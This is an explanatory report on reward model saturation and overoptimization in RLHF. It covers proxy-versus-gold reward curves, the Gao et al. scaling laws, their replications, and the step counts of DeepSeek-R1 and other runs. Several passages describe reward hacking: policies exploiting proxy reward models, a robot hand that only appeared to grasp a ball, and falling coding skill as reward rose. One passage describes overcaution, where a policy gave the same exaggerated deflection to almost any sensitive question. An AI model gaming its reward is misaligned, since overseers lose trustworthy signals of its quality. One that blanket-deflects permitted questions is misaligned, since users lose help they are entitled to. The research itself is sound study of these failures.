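# Reward model saturation in reinforcement learning: why the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls

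## What is a reward model, and what does it mean for one to saturate?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another AI system, such as a chatbot's answers, by predicting how well people would like them. Developers need one because people can often recognize a good answer without being able to write a rule for it, and because paying people to judge every output of a long training run would cost too much. Developers instead collect a limited number of human judgments, fit the reward model to them, and use its scores in place of further judgments. They then train the chatbot to score well using reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make a system's better-rewarded actions more frequent. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became famous with ChatGPT, and developers now use it alongside other kinds of training.

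The reward model's score is a proxy for the true objective, which might be correct answers or lasting benefit to the user. In many runs, the score keeps rising while the answers improve for a while, then stop improving, and then may get worse. Saturation is the point after which more training against the same reward model no longer raises the true objective.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the policy. In RLHF it starts as a language model that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate human-written answers. Imitation is limited because good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities such as tone or tact have no single correct version to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal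 one, and RLHF relies on this difference.

In the survey's running example, which is a real comparison, a person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, since political positions change. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer make up one item of preference data, and a reward model learns from many such items.

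*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early version of the loop, used to train a policy to summarize Reddit posts. For each post, the researchers gathered summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the starting policy and the original human-written summaries, and asked human evaluators to pick the better one in each pair. They fitted a reward model to those choices, then trained the policy by reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score. The loop can repeat with new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs. Saturation arises within a single round, where the reward model stays fixed while the policy keeps changing.

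### From comparisons to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. The network reads a prompt and an answer together and returns a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects these scores to human choices. For two answers A and B to the same prompt:

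P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%.

Fitting the network means making the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the observed choice:

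loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater in the example chose A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss, which raises the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with the largest adjustments where the prediction was most wrong. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers typically go through the data only once because more passes risk fitting the quirks of the particular comparisons.

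The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1, so a proxy reward of 3 has no meaning until someone chooses a zero point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted every reward model they studied so that the starting policy's outputs scored 0 on average. A more important limitation for what follows is that the comparisons tie the score to human opinion only for outputs like the ones people compared, and the score is an extrapolation for other outputs.

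### Training against the score

Developers could simply train the policy to get the highest score it can. Because the reward model is imperfect, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting point:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy π generates, π_ref is a reference policy (normally the starting one), and β sets the strength of the penalty.

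The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Each possible answer contributes its probability under the trained policy multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to its probability under the starting policy, and the divergence is the sum of these contributions. If the starting policy gives each of two answers a 50% chance and training shifts this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Identical distributions have a divergence of 0. There are too many possible paragraphs of text to sum over, so trainers estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the trained policy and averaging the difference in log probability between the two policies.

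The coefficient β strongly affects how much a difference in score changes the policy. Lambert shows that the policy that exactly maximizes this objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A one-point lead in score therefore multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A lead caused by an error in the reward model has the same effect as one that reflects a real difference in quality. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning experiments, and Lambert reports that many developers do the same when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

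Two algorithms are most often used to raise this objective. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value network, predicts the reward to expect. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. PPO makes the words of an answer more probable where the advantage is positive and less probable where it is negative. It also clips each update, so that a word stops contributing to the change once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the desired direction.

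*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value network. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Four answers with rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 1 get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the policy shifts toward the first answer and away from the last.

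Best-of-n samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, without training the policy. It still moves the distribution of outputs away from the starting policy, by log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that too much best-of-n selection also damages true quality, so a defect in PPO or GRPO cannot be the whole explanation for the decline.

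### The three phases of a run

The invented figures below show how a training run typically goes. True quality is the share of prompts on which careful judges prefer the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's, so it begins at 50%.

| Training step | Proxy reward | True quality | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50% | Start |
| 100 | 0.9 | 59% | Both rise |
| 200 | 1.6 | 66% | Both rise |
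| 400 | 2.5 | 70% | True quality levels off |
| 500 | 2.8 | 70% | True quality levels off |
| 700 | 3.3 | 66% | True quality falls |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 57% | True quality falls |

The reward model saturates at about step 400, but a trainer who watches only the proxy reward can't tell, because the score keeps rising. Its growth slows a little, as it also does in healthy training.

The Bradley–Terry formula quantifies the divergence. Read literally, a lead of 0.9 points at step 100 implies that people would prefer the new answer roughly 71% of the time, while the judges prefer it 59% of the time. By step 1,000, the formula implies 98%, and the judges prefer the new answer 57% of the time. Although the score overstated the improvement from the beginning, this did no harm for the first few hundred steps because the score and the true quality still rose together. The policy at step 1,000 still beats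 the starting policy, but it is worse than the version from step 400, despite 600 more steps of training.

Some real training runs end before the decline begins, and others plateau so briefly that true quality falls almost as soon as it stops rising. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, observed both the rise and the later fall, and fitted curves to them.

When a reward model saturates, it stops being useful for improving the policy being trained. The term is slightly loose, because the model's weights do not change during the run, and the same model may still rank the outputs of a less trained policy quite well.

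### Overoptimization, overfitting and the other "reward saturation"

Overoptimization is training past the point of saturation, so that the true objective falls while the proxy reward rises. In the table it begins somewhere after step 500. The distinction matters because a trainer who stops at step 500 has wasted some computing time, while one who stops at step 1,000 has made the trained model worse. Writers often use "overoptimization" for both the plateau and the decline, so a report of it doesn't always mean that true quality fell.

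Overoptimization differs from overfitting, an older and more familiar problem. A network overfits when it memorizes its training examples, so it does better on them but worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts, but the proxy reward measures something other than what the developers want. Lambert concludes in *Lecture 9* that overoptimization is a problem of measurement, not generalization. That is right about the policy, but the reward model can itself fail to generalize. The same lecture lists overfitting of the reward model to its training comparisons as a source of error, and this can help cause overoptimization in the policy.

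"Saturation" also has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, call a prompt "reward-saturated" when all the answers that the policy samples for it receive the same maximum reward. Suppose the four answers in the GRPO example had all scored 3. Each score would equal the mean, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) calls this the vanishing-advantage problem. *GRRM* (2026), on machine translation, uses "score saturation" for a grader that gives its top score so often that the differences within a group nearly disappear. Such prompts can also make a run level off, because they leave the policy without a learning signal. When a reward model saturates in the sense of the table, the policy still receives a strong signal and follows it, but the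 signal no longer leads to better answers.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training with automatic checks, uses "saturation" only for a model that has reached its ceiling on a task, such as 94–95% on a set of grade-school math problems. It uses "collapse" for the state in which every answer in a group gets the same reward, so what Yang and colleagues call saturation is one form of what Verma calls collapse. The quickest way to tell which meaning an author intends is to look at the proxy reward. If it is flat, the author probably means a task ceiling or groups of identical scores. If it is rising while quality stays flat, the reward model has saturated.

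### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind the divergence is Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about monetary policy: a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

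- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for error, as when a basketball team picks its players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019).
- Extremal: optimization reaches unusual cases in which the ordinary relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, like winds too strong for the gauge.
- Causal: someone acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who raises marks without teaching anything.
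- Adversarial: another agent with its own goals exploits the measure, like the breeders in the story of colonial India who raised cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

The variants often occur together, but they do not all predict the same curve. Gao and colleagues show that if regressional error were the only problem and were well behaved (normally distributed, for instance), true quality would lag behind the score but never fall as the score rose. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make a related distinction between a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. The weak form resembles the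 plateau in the table, and the strong form the decline.

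## How is the gap between proxy and true reward measured, and what shape does it have?

To tell a plateau from a decline, researchers have to measure the true objective many times during a run, and human judgments cost too much to do this. Estimating how often people prefer one policy to another takes about 2,400 comparisons for a margin of error of two percentage points. A curve with 20 measurements would need nearly 50,000 comparisons, and repeating it for ten reward models would need almost half a million. Most of the evidence about the shape of the gap therefore comes from studies that follow Gao and colleagues in replacing human judges with a large reward model.

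### A gold model in place of people

The researchers treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, as the true reward, and called it the gold reward. They used the starting policy to generate 100,000 pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and marked the answer with the higher gold reward in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized policies against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-n, and recorded the gold reward without using it in the optimization.

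Proxy and gold scores must be on a common scale to measure the gap between them. Gao and colleagues divided the gold rewards by their standard deviation, then rescaled each proxy's scores so that the preference probabilities they implied matched the gold model's as closely as possible. A gold reward of 1 on this scale means one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

Using a gold model makes true reward easy to measure, but it leaves out several problems that matter in practice. Human raters sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the experiment can't measure harm caused by the difference between what raters choose and what they want. The labels are also free of disagreement, whereas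 human annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75% of comparisons, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). The gold and proxy models may also share mistakes because both were built from similar language models, which would make the measured gap smaller than the gap between the proxy and human opinion. Finally, the policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for policies that can.

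### How far the policy has moved

The experiments relate the gold reward to d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. Taking the square root makes d behave like an ordinary distance, because the divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy. For example, shifting a 50–50 choice between two answers to 51–49 gives a divergence of 0.0002 nats, and shifting it twice as far, to 52–48, gives 0.0008. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

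For best-of-n, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n follows from a short calculation. Rank all the answers that the starting policy might produce by proxy score, and let u run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n samples falls at u with density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1 as n grows. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

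KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The second step works because log u averages −1/n for the best of n samples. The formula gives 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. Once n is large, each tenfold increase in sampling adds only about 2.3 nats, so best-of-n takes a great deal of compute well before it moves far from the starting policy.

The formula assumes that no two samples tie. If the starting policy had only ten equally likely answers, the divergence could never exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, however large n became. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact divergence in such cases, where the exact value levels off. For long answers to open-ended prompts, repeats are rare, so the formula is a reasonable approximation.

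KL divergence is a good measure of optimization within one method, but a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also to lower it. A policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, such as preferring one synonym to another, which adds to the divergence without raising either score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

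### The two laws and their peaks

Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward R. For best-of-n:

R = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning:

R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α governs how steeply the gold reward climbs at first, and β governs how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. The researchers estimate both from the data, separately for each method. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty strength β in the training objective.)

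Setting the slope to zero gives both peaks. The best-of-n law has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, at a height of α²/4β. The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples per prompt. It returns to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt. Nobody runs best-of-n that far, and experiments usually show only the beginning of a decline.

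The slope of the reinforcement learning law is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

Substituting this into the law gives a peak gold reward of βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the gold reward there is 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79. The gain falls back to zero when log d = α/β, which here is at d = 12.2, or about 148 nats. The table follows the curve for these illustrative values.

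| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 36 | 6.0 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 196 | 14.0 | −0.78 |

The policy makes more than half of its possible gain in the first nat of KL divergence, and past 148 nats it is worse than it was before training. The curve is also very flat near its peak. For any α and β, the gold reward stays within 5% of its maximum from about half the peak's KL divergence to nearly 1.8 times it, or from 10 to 35 nats in this example. A run that ends in that range will seem to have reached a plateau, even if the gold reward would fall with more training.

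### What changes the curve

The size of the reward model had the clearest effect. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models gave higher peaks in true reward. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, with only β falling as the reward model grew.

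A small fall in β changes the peak a lot because β appears in an exponent. In the illustration above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09. This sensitivity also makes the law hard to use for planning, since a small error in the fitted β becomes a large error in the predicted stopping point.

More comparisons also raised the gold reward and narrowed the gap, but only above a threshold. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Averaged over model sizes, the loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and did not change the gold reward, so the proxies needed new examples and not just longer training. Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to pass the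 threshold. The researchers note that this finding contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of the setup.

The effect of model size followed a simple law, but no such law was found for the amount of data. There was weak evidence that the two are interchangeable, because proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons seemed to withstand about the same amount of optimization, whether that loss came from model size or from data.

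Policy size had little effect on over-optimization in experiments by Gao and colleagues. They optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. This is some reassurance that larger policies don't find a proxy's errors faster, but the evidence covers only two policy sizes, both small by current standards.

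### Where the laws hold and where they fail

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when their data reached only n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the gold reward followed the predicted curve. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker, because they had already seen full runs when they chose it. They fitted that formula to the early part of each run and compared its predictions with the rest.

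That law can't be right at the very start of training, because −β log d grows without limit as d approaches zero, making the curve infinitely steep there. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this but gave much worse predictions at large distances. Replacing log d with a power of d also fixes it but adds a third coefficient, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

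The proxy reward was harder to predict than the gold reward. It looks linear in d, but for best-of-n it curves slightly, enough that a linear fit is poor. Fitting the gold reward's formulas to it gave values that were too low at large d. The gap is the difference between the two curves, and only the gold curve has a formula that works, so the laws are of limited use for describing the gap. In practice, a trainer sees the proxy curve and wants to infer the gold one, and the laws do not help much with that unless someone has already measured gold reward in a comparable run.

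### The same hump without a separate reward model

Direct preference methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. Since the best policy for a given reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), with β once more the penalty strength, the policy's probabilities also reveal the reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, it is

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

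Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known of these methods, uses this implicit reward in the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so training makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. There is no separate proxy whose score could rise while quality falls, so it was not obvious that overoptimization would occur.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarize Reddit posts using DPO, IPO (which has a squared loss) and SLiC (which has a hinge loss), at three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and seven strengths of the KL penalty. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model's summary beat the one in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the penalty weakened and the KL divergence grew. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimization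 almost immediately. The largest was more resistant, and showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a weak penalty did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data and got worse after that.

The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the logarithmic one. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall, but they are not enough to choose between the two formulas. *RePO* (2025) fits the reinforcement learning law to GPT-4 win rates for a direct method that has no reference policy and hence no KL divergence to compute. The horizontal axis is instead the average margin between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers, and the law still fits. A two-coefficient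 curve that fits humps on such different axes is a useful description, but the good fit is weak evidence about what causes the hump.

### Replications with open models

The original study used OpenAI's private models. Coste and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with public ones: a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion, trained on human preferences. They also ran it with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among raters. Policies still overoptimized individual proxies under both PPO and best-of-n with n up to 12,500.

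*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used the same gold model with a smaller policy and 6,000 PPO steps, mostly over eight random seeds. Overoptimization occurred again, and some of it remained even after several rounds of retraining the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a gold model built on Llama 3 8B. With a smaller dataset, the proxy was less accurate and the decline under PPO began earlier, which agrees with the effect of data size in the 2022 study.

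Some later experiments have used a larger difference in size between the gold and proxy models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also provided a scaling law for the number of comparisons, which the original study lacked.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, moved the experiment to creative writing. Their proxies are language models that read two stories and write which is better. The gold judge is a larger model of the same kind, with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes. They measured quality with Elo ratings, which are calculated from who beats whom, as in chess. In one run, a policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, a 300-point gap means the later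 version would win only about 15% of its comparisons with the earlier one. By then, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge that had no training in judging stories rated higher, at 542.

The gold judge agreed with 79% of Reddit's preferences between human-written stories, but the researchers caution that this does not show that it reliably judges the unusual stories a heavily optimized policy writes. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

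Not every replication finds a fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families for 600 steps, with a mild KL penalty. Instead of one gold model they averaged two from different families, and they checked the result against outside judges, which agreed with it on about 85 to 87% of the pairs they decided. They summarize the gap in one number, the capture index:

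capture index = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

An index of 0 means all of the proxy gain is real, 1 means none of it is, and anything above 1 means quality has fallen below where it started. By the end of training the index was between 0.41 and 0.66, so roughly half of the proxy gain was not real. Yet the gold reward leveled off, losing at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak, even though the policies had moved 112 to 261 nats from the start. The gold reward did not fall under best-of-n either, up to n = 256. More data narrowed the gap. At n = 64, the average index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

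Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. They may be right, but the plateau could also be the flat top of the 2022 curve, and only longer runs could distinguish these explanations. Best-of-n with 256 samples reaches a KL divergence of 4.5 nats, less than half as far as the original experiment went.

Comparing the highest measurement with the final one exaggerates a decline, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually high partly by luck. In their study's simulations with no true decline, this method reported an average drop of 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as large as the largest drop in the real runs. Smoothing the curve first reduced the false drop to 0.02, and the figures for the real runs use this smoothed version. Small declines are therefore somewhat suspect in studies that simply pick out the best checkpoint.

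### Must the curve rise and then fall?

An imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks answers as the true objective does, so best-of-n selection against it cannot lower quality, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. The effect on quality depends on how the errors are distributed across answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) built a proxy that matched the true reward except among its highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As n increased, true reward first rose and then fell.

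They also state a theorem that, as n grows, true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This allows four shapes: steady improvement, the familiar rise and then fall, decline from the start, and a dip followed by recovery. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. If quality goes up and down repeatedly as the proxy score rises, the best-of-n average can do the same. For example, if quality is 1 + sin(log(−log u)), where u is the proxy rank between 0 and 1, the average keeps changing direction as n grows. The theorem's conclusion does hold when quality changes direction at most once as u increases.

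On a single prompt, the gold reward can rise and fall repeatedly as n grows. Gao and colleagues give the best-of-n winners for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 1, the answer rambled about mussels and had a gold reward of −0.52. At n = 10, the winner was the right answer, a sponge, at 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the winner was a tornado, at −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The proxy reward never fell from one winner to the next. The smooth curves of the two laws appear only in averages over many prompts.

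## After how many training steps does it set in, and how do trainers notice?

The laws in the previous section measure training in nats, but trainers plan runs in steps, and no single number of steps marks saturation. In two recent training reports, developers used learned reward models for 400 and 29 steps, but trained on automatic checks for as many as 10,400. These figures record when the developers chose to stop, and true quality may have peaked earlier or might have kept rising.

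### DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps

The clearest case is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. Throughout this stage, automatic checks rewarded correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems. The developers added general requests, and the reward models that scored the answers to them, only for the last 400 steps, because they had found that more steps with a preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

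The developers trained the main reward model, which scored helpfulness, on another model's comparisons instead of people's. They had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model, compare two answers to the same request. They ran each comparison four times, with the answers in random order so that any bias toward the first position would cancel out, and averaged the results. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and made sure that preferred and rejected answers were of similar length, which left 66,000 pairs. They trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe.

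Reward hacking occurred despite these precautions. A figure in the supplement shows that as training with the helpfulness reward model continued, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. This is good evidence that training damaged a skill the reward model did not measure, but it does not show when users would have started to like the answers less.

The released model avoided the worst of this. Over the whole final stage, its Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029, and its score on ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests judged by GPT-4, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The ArenaHard gain may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the reward model's training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format.

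The developers write that for tasks without a reliable reward signal, they relied on human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only "hundreds of steps." They trained R1-Zero, a sister model, for 10,400 steps on automatic checks alone, with the same batch size and learning rate. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, with a jump after step 8,200, when the developers doubled the permitted answer length. The type of reward probably explains much of the difference in training length, but R1-Zero also had more to learn because it started from a model with no training in answering questions.

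### Step counts in other runs

*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, puts its learned reward model in the last stage for a similar reason, to give the policy less time to exploit it. The developers released the checkpoint from iteration 29. By then, the win rate on a set of creative writing prompts had risen from 38.6% to 53.0%, while the scores they monitored in mathematics and instruction following had changed by at most 1.3 points. In an earlier stage, which trained the model to search the web, a language model compared the trained model's answers with known ones. Over 40 steps, the reward and the pass rate on 200 held-out questions rose together.

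The table also includes a small experiment on legal questions, in which *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) used a hand-written formula as the proxy. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the policy's weights.

| Run | Reward | Steps | Answers per step | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Automatic checks | 10,400 | 512 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Accuracy rose to 77.9% |
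| R1, final stage | Automatic checks, plus reward models in the last 400 steps | 1,700 | 512 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Developers limited the preference reward to avoid hacking |
| Rufus-Air, search stage | Language model with known answers | 40 | 512, in two updates | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Reward and pass rate rose together |
| Rufus-Air, last stage | Learned reward model | 29 | – | – | Writing improved, other scores held |
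| Legal questions | Hand-written formula | 476 | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Accuracy fell by step 45 |

Some experiments that measured quality separately show when the decline came. The story-writing policy of Raychev and colleagues had fallen 300 rating points from its peak by step 460, and a run with rubric rewards, described in a later section, peaked near step 240. But the policies of Wang and colleagues were still close to their best after 600 steps.

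### Earlier evidence from people, split data and benchmarks

Few studies have asked people to rate policies at many levels of optimization. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* did this by training a range of policies against an early version of its reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and having labelers compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization the labelers' ratings fell further and further below the reward model's predictions. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences. The study orders its policies by KL divergence, so it does not give a step count.

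Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for the same effect without collecting more human ratings. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to check the result. The two average scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the one used for checking. They repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust.

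Different goals in the same run can also saturate at different times. At an earlier stage of the Anthropic project, the policy answered almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated response, such as advice to seek therapy. Its scores on harmful requests had reached the top of the range in the reward model's training data, but its scores on ordinary requests were still well within that range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness while helpfulness still had room to improve.

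In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on more than 200,000 prompts, or over 1,500 updates of 128 prompts each. The reward rose steadily throughout, but scores on most reasoning benchmarks, including MATH and LiveCodeBench (a programming test), rose quickly at first and then hardly moved.

Using more computing power in other ways also produced small gains. The average score on five benchmarks was 50.7 before reinforcement learning. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised it to 52.3 using four sampled answers per prompt and to 53.0 using sixteen. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the scores were 53.5 and 53.6. Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. The average gain on reasoning tasks was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

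A rising reward with flat benchmarks suggests saturation but does not prove it. About 40% of the data was general chat, so part of the rise in reward may reflect better conversation, which the reasoning benchmarks do not measure. Best-of-n selection with the same reward models improved results considerably more than PPO did. The reward models could therefore still identify better answers than the policy had learned to give, so some of the plateau may be due to the training method. Hou and colleagues mention both the reward model and the optimization method as possible causes.

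More prompts do not necessarily help either. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raised the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% and 50%, and overall performance fell noticeably. The paper suggests that good training prompts are scarce.

### Why a step count does not carry over

A reward model saturates when the policy has moved too far toward the outputs that it overrates, and the distance covered in one step varies from run to run. Suppose every update moves the policy a small distance s in the same direction. After t updates, with d again the square root of the KL divergence:

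d = s · t, so KL = s² · t²

Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues observed that the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew roughly in proportion to t², where t is the number of training steps. This is the growth expected when successive updates point in a similar direction. If they pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel out, and the divergence would grow only in proportion to t.

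The learning rate directly affects s. The illustrative curve in the previous section peaks at 20 nats, with a gold reward of 1.79. Suppose a run reaches that point at step 400. If doubling the learning rate doubles s, the peak comes at step 200. At step 400 the faster run is at 80 nats, and its gold reward has fallen to about 1.1. A trainer who copied the 400-step limit from the first run but used the doubled learning rate would train well past the peak.

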